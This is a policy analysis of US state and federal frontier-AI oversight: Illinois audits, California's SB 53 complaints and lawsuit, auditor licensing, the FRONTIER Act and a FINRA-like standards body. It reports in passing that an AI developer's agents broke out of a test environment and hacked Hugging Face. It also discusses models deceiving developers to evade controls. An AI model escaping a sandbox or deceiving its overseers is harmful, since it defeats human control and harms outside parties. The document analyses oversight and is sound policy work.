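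The audit covers the whole section of the Act on frameworks and reports, including the ban on false statements. An auditor therefore has to consider whether the company published its claims about catastrophic risk and whether they are true. This is the only regular accuracy check in the three laws. It doesn't cover adequacy, because the company decides in its framework which risks are acceptable.

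Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency agency and the attorney general. Both can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too, to protect trade secrets or security. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports from freedom of information requests, so its drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some, but it does not explain how. A company that redacts an embarrassing finding as a trade secret might therefore keep it from the state as well as the public.

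The rules on the auditor's independence are basic. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace it the following year. The Act has no waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and no state body approves auditors or inspects their work. California has considered official lists of approved verifiers or auditors in two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405.

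Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but barely exist for frontier AI. Two competent auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same company in 2028, each using a defensible method. The AI Assurance Levels would help readers compare the audits, but Illinois does not require auditors to use them.

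Illinois will require large developers to have a safety framework from January 2028. The duty to publish transparency reports has no separate date and appears to begin when the Act takes effect in January 2027. For a year, large developers will therefore have to summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. In practice, most can use the framework they publish for California.

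### California's first complaints

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made the first public accusation under the law. It claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires only that a company adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", communicate honestly about it and not violate it. The group argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. *OpenAI disputes watchdog allegation it violated California’s new AI law* (2026), a copy of Fortune's story, quotes a spokesperson who said the company was confident it had complied.

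The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. It does not appear to have announced a decision on the complaint since, so the companies still do not know how it interprets an ambiguous framework.

In September the Midas Project made the more specific accusation that OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra lacked risk tiers the company had promised. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI* (2026), a Romanian account of Fortune's reporting, explains that OpenAI made this promise in its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. The company said it would assess each new model for cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and give it a tier from one to three in each category. The tier would determine the safeguards.

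OpenAI denied any breach. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explained how its practices fit the regulations. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework has no separate assessment of loss of control.

Readers cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers but left them out of the cards, or never assigned them. If it left them out, the dispute is about how much detail a "summary" of results must contain. If it never assigned them, it may have failed to comply with its own framework, a more serious charge. Anyone with access to OpenAI's internal assessments could quickly find out, but SB 53 gives no official a routine right to see them.

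Then on 16 November the attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a different matter. In July, the company's agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" and accused OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). His office presented the case as public nuisance and unfair competition, areas of law much older than SB 53.

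The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* cites a Politico report that the attack fell outside SB 53's rules on disclosure and enforcement. The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Three of its four parts require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour. A lawyer could make the plausible but uncertain argument that this exception does not apply to a hacking test, because the test was not designed to bring out deception of OpenAI. But a company deciding whether to report itself can choose the narrower reading of the definition.

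The older laws also offer Bonta stronger remedies that SB 53 does not provide. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the conduct.

The case also gives an early idea of how well an attorney general can obtain evidence. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes how fifteen states joined in demanding transparency from the company in August. Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena under his office's general powers. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint describes OpenAI's response as "a smattering of publicly available information",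 along with blog posts and some redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and published detailed reports on the attack. No court has yet tested either account.

### What a violation costs

For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, a $1 million penalty is 0.005% of annual revenue, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The $3 million maximum for a repeat violation in New York or Illinois is 0.015%. The EU's limit of 3% would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

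Few violations come to light with certainty, so a company that thinks only about money would consider

expected cost = penalty × chance of detection

If the chance of detection is 10%, the expected cost is $100,000 in California and $60 million in the EU. Suppose finishing a proper risk assessment would delay a release by a week and cost the developer $4 million, about 1% of its revenue for that week. A $1 million fine would not deter it from skipping the assessment even if detection were certain, whereas a $600 million fine would deter it if the chance of detection were above about 0.7%.

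This comparison uses the maximum penalties, which regulators rarely impose, and assumes one violation. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation without explaining how to count violations, and an attorney general might treat a report with 20 misleading statements as 20 violations. Even then, the maximum of $20 million would be only 0.1% of this developer's revenue. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation under the unfair competition claim, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). He would need to prove 400 violations to reach the maximum for one violation under SB 53.

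A company found to have lied about catastrophic risk could lose far more than the fine, because investors could sue, business customers could leave, and staff might quit. Like the fine, these losses depend on someone discovering the lie, so the Illinois audit may deter false statements more than a tenfold increase in California's fines would.

### Elected enforcers and a donor-funded centre

Voters elect the attorney general in all three states, so a governor who wants to protect a local industry cannot simply replace one. That matters most in California, which attracted $366 billion in AI-linked venture capital in 2026, according to an August report cited by the Los Angeles Times. Half of that money was connected to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, it helped turn a state deficit into a surplus, but Attorney General Rob Bonta still sued OpenAI.

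Elections also give attorneys general a reason to seek publicity, and suing a famous company over a frightening incident brings more of it than pursuing an obscure company over a late report. OpenAI complained that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Attorneys general also have many other laws to enforce. New York's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The unit should help her office build some expertise.

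DIGIT has less protection from politics. It reports to the head of the financial regulator, who works for the governor, and the RAISE Act gives its leaders no fixed term. Hochul used her September announcement about the law to attack President Trump's record on AI safety. A future governor who wanted lighter regulation could leave posts empty without the legislature repealing the law.

DIGIT's funding is safer because large developers must pay shares of its costs, as they will in Illinois, so a company cannot punish the office by withholding a voluntary contribution. If ten companies divided the $10.4 million budget equally, each would pay about $1 million, as much as the maximum fine for a first violation. In Illinois, however, penalties go into a fund connected with the attorney general's office, which gives the enforcer a small financial reason to sue.

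New York has also set up a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, a public institution. It will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review safety frameworks. The Paypers reports that it has $55 million in donations and capital, more than five times the implementation budget, so the centre may have more technical capacity than the office it advises. But the RAISE Act does not mention the centre or give it any right to information. The centre can read the frameworks, which are public, and test released models, but it will need the developers' permission to see anything else.

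The centre's independence depends on who the donors are and what they were promised. A donor with shares in one AI company would have an interest in how the centre judges that company and its competitors. To address this, the university could publish the donors' names and the terms of each gift, and keep donors out of decisions on staff and projects.

### Regulating models or companies

All three laws classify models by amount of computation and companies by revenue. This combination is a compromise in a wider debate over whether regulation should focus on models or companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that the main trigger for frontier regulation should be a characteristic of the company, such as its spending on AI research and development.

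There are good reasons to start with the company. Security, internal use of unreleased models and the honesty of risk assessments depend on how the whole organisation works. The July attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a law that applied only at release would not have covered it. Training computation is also becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. Through distillation, a developer can use a very strong model to train a smaller one, which may stay below 10²⁶ operations. The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered some distilled models, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, but the final definition omits that provision.

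Revenue is also easier to confirm, because companies prepare accounts and many must publish them, while outsiders usually cannot count the operations used in training. In the dispute over GPT-4.1, a numerical threshold would have given OpenAI a clearer rule, but the public would still have had to rely on OpenAI's own figure. When California reviews its definitions each year, it must consider whether outsiders can verify them.

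The case for regulating models rather than companies is that a dangerous model is dangerous whoever makes it. A start-up with several billion dollars from investors and almost no sales could train a model as capable as OpenAI's. Under the three laws, it would have to publish only the basic report, without any risk assessment. A spending test would cover that start-up, but not a company that produced a dangerous model cheaply. Tests based on a company's finances can also burden a large firm's harmless products, unless the law limits the duties to certain models.

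A supervisor of model cards needs some rules that apply to companies and others that apply to individual models. A card describes one model, and customers need information about the version they are considering, but the card's claims depend on company-wide records and staff. A sensible division would be to base registration and audit requirements on a company's size or spending, and each card's due date on the model's release. The criteria for requiring a full card could include measured abilities as well as computation, so that a small distilled model with dangerous skills would still need one.

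## Government-licensed private verifiers: California and the FRONTIER Act

Illinois will make large developers pay for an annual audit, but no state body approves the auditors. From 2029, California will control who may audit AI companies, but it does not require any company to be audited. A bill in Congress would combine the two approaches by requiring the largest developers to hire a federally licensed verifier. Both California and the bill use the term independent verification organisation (IVO) for a private body that a government licenses or designates to check AI developers.

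### The case for licensing private checkers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government decide what results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy the services of one of these regulators but could choose which. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would take away the licence of any that performed badly.

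A legislature might decide, for example, that no released model may give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous pathogen. One verifier might test for this with laboratory trials and another with written questions and expert reviewers. A verifier could adopt a better method within weeks, while an agency might need a year or more to amend a regulation. A private verifier could also offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, which New York's DIGIT would struggle to match.

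Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a voluntary version. A developer could seek certification from a government-authorised private body and would in exchange gain protection from some lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. That protection gives developers a reason to take part without requiring them to, but people harmed by a certified model could lose the chance to claim compensation from its developer.

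Both proposals rely on a government being able to recognise a good verifier even if it cannot test a frontier model itself. A government could plausibly check a verifier's qualifications, conflicts of interest and record keeping, but it is less likely to be able to judge the quality of a verdict on catastrophic risk, because years may pass before an event proves the verdict wrong.

### California's register of auditors

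Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, the first bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a transparency report meets SB 53 would probably count. A test of a model's hacking ability, like Irregular's work on GPT-6 Astra, might not, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls.

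Registration is mostly paperwork. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, auditors submit their qualifications, a description of their services and a written operating procedure. They must keep reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The agency can investigate misconduct, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants are exempt from some of these rules because another state board already regulates them.

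The independence rules are stricter. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not evaluate its own earlier work. It also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client company within the previous 12 months.

The 12-month gap applies only before an audit. Earlier versions of the bill also barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it, according to the digests on CalMatters. The final law forbids them only to seek or accept a job there during the audit, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating a salary with the company a few days later.

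Each report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, the remedies for any deficiencies, and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. Such an audit could probably have settled whether OpenAI had assigned the risk tiers that the Midas Project could not find in OpenAI's system cards. But the auditor delivers the report to the company, and the digest mentions no duty to publish it.

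### The voluntary tier and the effect of an audit

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher tier of auditors called IVOs. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) directs the agency to designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing suitable tests. Applicants must submit their proposed methods. The agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons such as misleading statements, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity. Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

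SB 813 lists what the agency must consider but sets few firm requirements. BSA, which represents software companies, objected that the bill contains few objective minimum qualifications. The agency can still add some when it writes the criteria. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts, so the companies will help shape the standards for their own verifiers.

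The legislature considered two more ambitious designs. An early version resembled Ball's proposal, and LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes its legal presumption, which could have protected developers of certified models in civil lawsuits. In another version, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, a state commission would have written minimum and advanced standards for audits.

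The final law offers developers much less. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, an audit conducted under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the defendant, since a plaintiff could point to a deficiency that the auditor found and the company ignored. A company that expects bad findings might therefore decide it is safer not to commission an audit.

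### From voluntary audits to the November report

On 18 September, nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued Executive Order N-9-26, which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from January 2028 to 1 May 2027. The register of auditors must also open in 2027, although Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. The ban on unregistered auditors still begins in 2029.

The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on whether IVOs should verify frontier companies' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments. Another proposal was to place verifiers inside the companies. Newsom appointed four experts, including Hadfield, to advise on the work (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

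The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and Newsom released it two days later. It goes well beyond the September laws. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. Because the standards would cover transparency as well as safety and security, the verifiers' work could include checking model cards.

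CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the report also suggests considering having the state assign evaluations to auditors. A surcharge on audit fees would help pay for CalCompute, a planned public computing service. In an emergency, officials could order a dangerous model shut down.

None of this is binding unless the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

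### The model-card duty in the FRONTIER Act

The federal proposal began in June 2026 as part of a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, then turned that part into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. They introduced it on 23 July.

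Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists "model cards" among the bill's requirements, but the bill uses the term "transparency report". The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a developer to publish this report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The required contents, including those on risk, are similar to those in the state laws, and summaries would have to be machine-readable, as in Illinois.

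All frontier developers would have to publish a report, but its risk items refer to assessments under a safety framework, which only "large" developers need to have. A smaller developer could therefore leave those items empty.

A large developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A "very large" developer had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test follows the argument for regulating companies by their investment in AI, but because a company must also meet the revenue test, a well-funded start-up with almost no sales would avoid the heavier duties, as it does under the state laws.

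California's ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk and related matters, while this one covers every required subject in the report, including intended uses. However, it applies only to the report, not to blog posts or interviews, and a prosecutor would have to show that the developer knew the statement was false.

The penalties could be much higher than California's. The limit is $1 million per violation, but each day of a continuing violation counts separately. A company that published a required report 22 days late, the length of Google's and OpenAI's delays in 2025, could owe up to $22 million. The US attorney general could also ask a court to order compliance, which would be the quickest way to get a missing report published.

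The bill does not assign an outside checker to verify the transparency report. Large developers need a yearly independent audit, but it covers compliance with their safety frameworks. Very large developers also need an IVO, which judges whether their framework, governance and safeguards are adequate. Either checker might notice a false claim in a model card. Illinois requires its audit to cover compliance with the ban on false statements. Congress could close this gap by adding the transparency report to the yearly audit.

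### How the government would license and remove verifiers

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the licensing rules within 180 days. An applicant would have to submit a plan describing its test methods, its staff's qualifications, its procedure for correcting problems, and how it would keep its methods current. The Under Secretary could grant a licence only after finding that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that its plan was adequate.

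The verifier would have a right of access to unredacted records, systems and staff, and would report at least every six months. It would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company could not negotiate over a draft the government had not seen. The company would have 14 days to explain how it would respond, and the verifier another seven to judge that response. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model.

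Outside emergencies, the bill does not itself force a company to adopt the verifier's recommendations. The Under Secretary could write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, and the strength of the system may depend on those rules.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the verifier lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or used obsolete methods. A verifier would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the company had failed to fix it. This exception would give verifiers a strong reason to record the problems they find.

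The table compares California's present laws with the two proposals.

| | California law | November recommendations | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must developers hire a verifier? | No | Yes | Yes, if very large |
| Who chooses the verifier? | The company | Possibly the state | The company |
| Who receives the full findings? | The company | State regulators | The company and the Under Secretary |
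| In force? | In stages, from 2027 | No | No |

The FRONTIER Act would also add an adequacy check, which the three state transparency laws lack. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but could cause a $1 trillion disaster. A verifier who put the chance of disaster at 1% would estimate an expected loss of $10 billion and approve the safeguards, while one who put it at 10% would estimate $100 billion and reject them. Nobody can currently measure such probabilities well enough to say which verifier is right. The standard also allows more danger when a model is more useful, even if the people at risk do not benefit.

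### An office without a budget

The June draft gave responsibility for licensing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an existing body in the Commerce Department, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains. It also authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money.

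*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that all of this disappeared from the July bill. The bill does not mention CAISI, authorises no funding for the new office and gives it no special power to hire. Fees from developers would cover only the cost of registering them. The author doubts that a new office could write the rules in 180 days, and this seems right, because the Commerce Department would first have to find someone to run the office.

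The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The bill gives the Under Secretary no fixed term or protection from removal, so a verifier's licence would depend on an official whom the Secretary could dismiss for being too strict or too lenient.

### State law and the bill's prospects

The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although "new" could be read to spare existing laws. If the bill does override existing laws, Illinois could lose its accuracy check and get no federal equivalent.

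California's register might survive because it regulates auditors rather than developers, but the November recommendations for compulsory testing probably would not. States could still enforce general laws, such as those behind California's lawsuit against OpenAI, and their attorneys general could opt in to enforcing the federal rules.

In September the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and Representative Ted Lieu called for a committee vote. It had evidently not become law by 18 November, when Newsom criticised Washington for failing to create any meaningful oversight. Unless both chambers pass the bill before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

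### Would verifiers compete to be lenient?

If companies choose their own verifiers, they may choose the least demanding. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (October 2026), Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. The danger may be greater in AI because only a handful of companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold, so a verifier that lost one client could lose much of its income.

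Fathom, an organisation that sponsored SB 813, replies that the FRONTIER Act sets one public standard and lets the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work is inadequate. Daniel King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, also prefers licensing verifiers to fixing detailed technical standards in law. The threat of revocation would deter a verifier from careless work if it expected its mistakes to be discovered.

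But serious accidents may be too rare to expose lenient work. If a careless verifier had a 2% chance each year of being caught by an accident, it would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without being caught (0.98¹⁰). The government needs another way to find bad assessments, and the FRONTIER Act offers one by letting the Under Secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings. If a different verifier repeated a random sample of assessments each year, the government could compare their results without waiting for a serious accident. The government would have to fund the repeat assessments or require the companies to pay for them.

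Even an honest verifier can achieve little. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a legal requirement. Siegel-Singh suggests that evaluators publish their work so that others can judge its quality. The FRONTIER Act partly meets this suggestion by requiring a public summary and a redacted copy of each assessment.

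### Paid by the company under examination

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, has heard from evaluators who feel they must be careful so that their clients will let them back in. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, CalMatters reports.

California's laws and the federal bill's rules for its yearly audit forbid fees that depend on the result. This prevents the crudest kind of bribery, but a company can still reward a favourable auditor with next year's contract. Companies can also pay in kind. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR did the analysis with a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack.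 It still published findings that embarrassed OpenAI, so the credits evidently did not keep it quiet, but an evaluator with fewer alternatives might be more cautious.

In September more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed an open letter calling for standards for independent evaluators. They urged frontier companies to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest, and to give several evaluation groups the same access as the company's own safety staff. The FRONTIER Act would provide nearly that much access, but it requires only one IVO per company. If several groups had this access, a company would gain less by pleasing or excluding any one of them.

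Siegel-Singh would have governments and companies pool money to pay evaluators, an idea that Anthropic has also endorsed. The California report suggests that the state assign the work, which would help even if companies kept paying. Experimental evidence from pollution audits supports separating auditors from their clients in this way. Officials could steer work towards verifiers they liked, but random assignment among qualified verifiers would limit that risk.

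### A small pool of experts

Many potential verifiers are former employees of AI companies. AB 1405 makes them wait only 12 months before auditing a former employer, and it does not stop someone who has just left Anthropic from auditing OpenAI. That person may know where to look for problems, but may also own Anthropic shares and benefit from a harsh report on a competitor. The general ban on interests that impair an auditor's independence should cover those shares, provided the auditor discloses them.

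The FRONTIER Act requires independence from the AI industry as a whole. The Under Secretary would have to decide how recent an industry job or how large a shareholding is acceptable, because a strict reading could disqualify most of the best candidates and a loose one would add little to an ordinary conflict-of-interest rule.

Verifiers also need a wide range of skills. O'Shaughnessy and his colleagues list privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety among the subjects evaluators may have to cover. The FRONTIER Act would let a verifier hire specialist subcontractors under the same conflict-of-interest rules while remaining responsible for the whole assessment.

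A shortage of IVOs could delay the system for years, because very large developers would not need one until a year after the government had licensed the first IVO with room for a client. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin. If only one small firm qualified, the deadline would start running for all of these developers, even though the firm could not serve them all. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of verifiers, their capacity and their independence.

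### Protection from lawsuits

The FRONTIER Act would protect verifiers, but not developers, from lawsuits. A licensed verifier could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The victim would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, and would still lose if the verifier had followed the Act and the government's rules. A company that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack involving such a model could recover nothing from the verifier, however careless the verifier had been.

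Verifiers have a reasonable case for some protection from liability. A firm that earns a few million dollars in fees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might be unable to insure against one. Without a limit on its liability, it might refuse the work or fill its reports with so many warnings that nobody could use them. Victims could still sue the developer, which usually has far more money to compensate them.

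Still, near-total immunity removes one of a verifier's main reasons to be careful, and the bill does not replace it with a fine. A verifier that knowingly misled the government could lose its licence, but the Act's financial penalties apply to developers. Capping damages at several times the verifier's fee and requiring insurance would keep the risk of liability affordable. Insurers would then have a reason to check how carefully verifiers work, and might charge careless ones higher premiums long before an accident gave the government grounds to revoke their licences.

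## The proposed US standards body and the White House accord

The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers compete for AI companies' business. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a single national body nine days before the bill's sponsors introduced it. Neither plan has become law. The White House has so far settled for a one-page accord with six companies, which promises some of the same checks but gives no one the power to enforce them.

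### What Hassabis proposed

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis called for a US "Standards Body" modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, funded by the brokerage industry, that makes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). AI companies would provide most of the new body's money, since it would have to pay for leading researchers and a great deal of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

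The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any company whose model passed certain thresholds would become a "Frontier Lab". Unlike the computation thresholds in the European and state laws, this test would cover dangerous distilled models. But a model has to be tested before anyone knows whether it is covered, and at that point only the developer has it. A developer that wanted to avoid the designation could test carelessly and report a score just below the threshold. Hassabis expects the label to carry prestige, which might attract companies while the scheme is voluntary but would attract fewer once the label meant a compulsory review.

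At first, labs would voluntarily share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not it was open. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats, deception and attempts to evade safeguards. The body would update them perhaps every quarter, and would eventually write its own tests that the labs had never seen. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs if the danger became serious enough.

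Thirty days is ten times as long as Apollo Research had with GPT-6 Astra. However, "up to" sets only a maximum, so a company could hand over its model two days before launch and still count as taking part.

Hassabis gives model cards a small role. "Publishing model cards with technical details" is one of several practices that labs would be "encouraged to adopt", along with strong cybersecurity and the vetting of key staff. He does not say that publication would later become compulsory. On this point the proposal is weaker than the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Google's late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have breached it.

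Even so, the body would be well placed to check a card's accuracy, because it would have its own results for the same model before the card came out. It could require developers to submit a draft card with the model, and then compare the two sets of scores. That would add little to the cost of testing.

### Supporters and the Treasury plan

Within days of the essay, news emerged that the administration was considering a similar body. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by Claims Journal, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan, and President Trump had not yet seen it. Bloomberg's sources did not specify which tests the regulator would use, who would fund it or what the SEC would do.

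AI companies had a practical reason to welcome a regulator, because a body with known tests and a fixed timetable would at least let them plan. In June the government had imposed export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily. OpenAI had made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies considered these demands excessive.

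Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all praised Hassabis's idea. In *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*, Peers says Jack Dorsey and several investors did too. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, was more sceptical of government approval for models in general, and said the United States was "tying itself in knots" while China caught up.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a stronger regulator: a federal agency like the one for aviation, with the power from its first day to block a release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he hoped to have his proposed standards body running before the end of 2026. Nobody appears to have created it by early December.

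### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA dates from 2007, when the brokers' existing self-regulator merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It writes rules, monitors markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes. More than 3,000 firms belong to it, and federal law requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join.

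FINRA can't make important rules alone. It files each proposed change with the SEC, which invites public comment and then approves or rejects it. The SEC can also amend FINRA's rules on its own initiative and remove a director or officer who wilfully abuses the position.

FINRA's examiners visit firms on a schedule based on risk. They can demand documents and sworn testimony, including from individual brokers, a power the European AI Office lacks when it investigates a model. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm, or bar a person from the industry. Since a firm needs membership to do business with the public, expulsion usually puts it out of business. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

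Governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy note a remaining worry about "composition drift", which a rule on seat numbers cannot prevent: public governors can acquire conflicts of interest of their own, and the board's attention then moves away from the public's priorities.

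FINRA's oversight of brokers' messages to the public is the part of its work closest to checking model cards. These messages, including advertisements, must be fair, balanced and not misleading, and firms must file some of them with FINRA for review. A literally true statement can still break this standard if it is unbalanced, so an AI regulator with a similar rule could have objected when OpenAI introduced Astra with its 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 without mentioning the harness.

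FINRA has had some serious failures. For years a member firm, Stanford Group, sold certificates of deposit from an offshore bank owned by the financier Allen Stanford, in a fraud of about $7 billion. In 2009 a special committee of FINRA's board found that the organisation had received warnings from several sources between 2003 and 2005 that the certificates might be fraudulent. FINRA responded weakly partly because it was unsure whether the certificates counted as securities and so fell within its mandate. Examiners of model cards could be similarly unsure whether their mandate covers a "preview" release, or a model that a company uses only internally.

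Defenders of self-regulation can reply that the government did no better. The SEC's inspector general later found that the agency's Fort Worth examiners had suspected Stanford of fraud since 1997. Defenders also point out that FINRA pays for thousands of specialists without taxpayers' money, and that the SEC could not examine so many brokers by itself. This second argument is good for brokers but much weaker for frontier AI, where a government agency would have only a handful of companies to examine.

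### From thousands of firms to six

A body like FINRA would work differently for AI because there are so few AI companies. If six developers paid equal shares, each would provide about 17% of the budget. An equal share among 3,000 brokers would be about 0.03%, although the largest brokers pay far more than the smallest. If a developer withdrew or was expelled, the body would lose a large part of its funding. The fees would therefore have to be compulsory, and a law would have to set them or specify how to calculate them.

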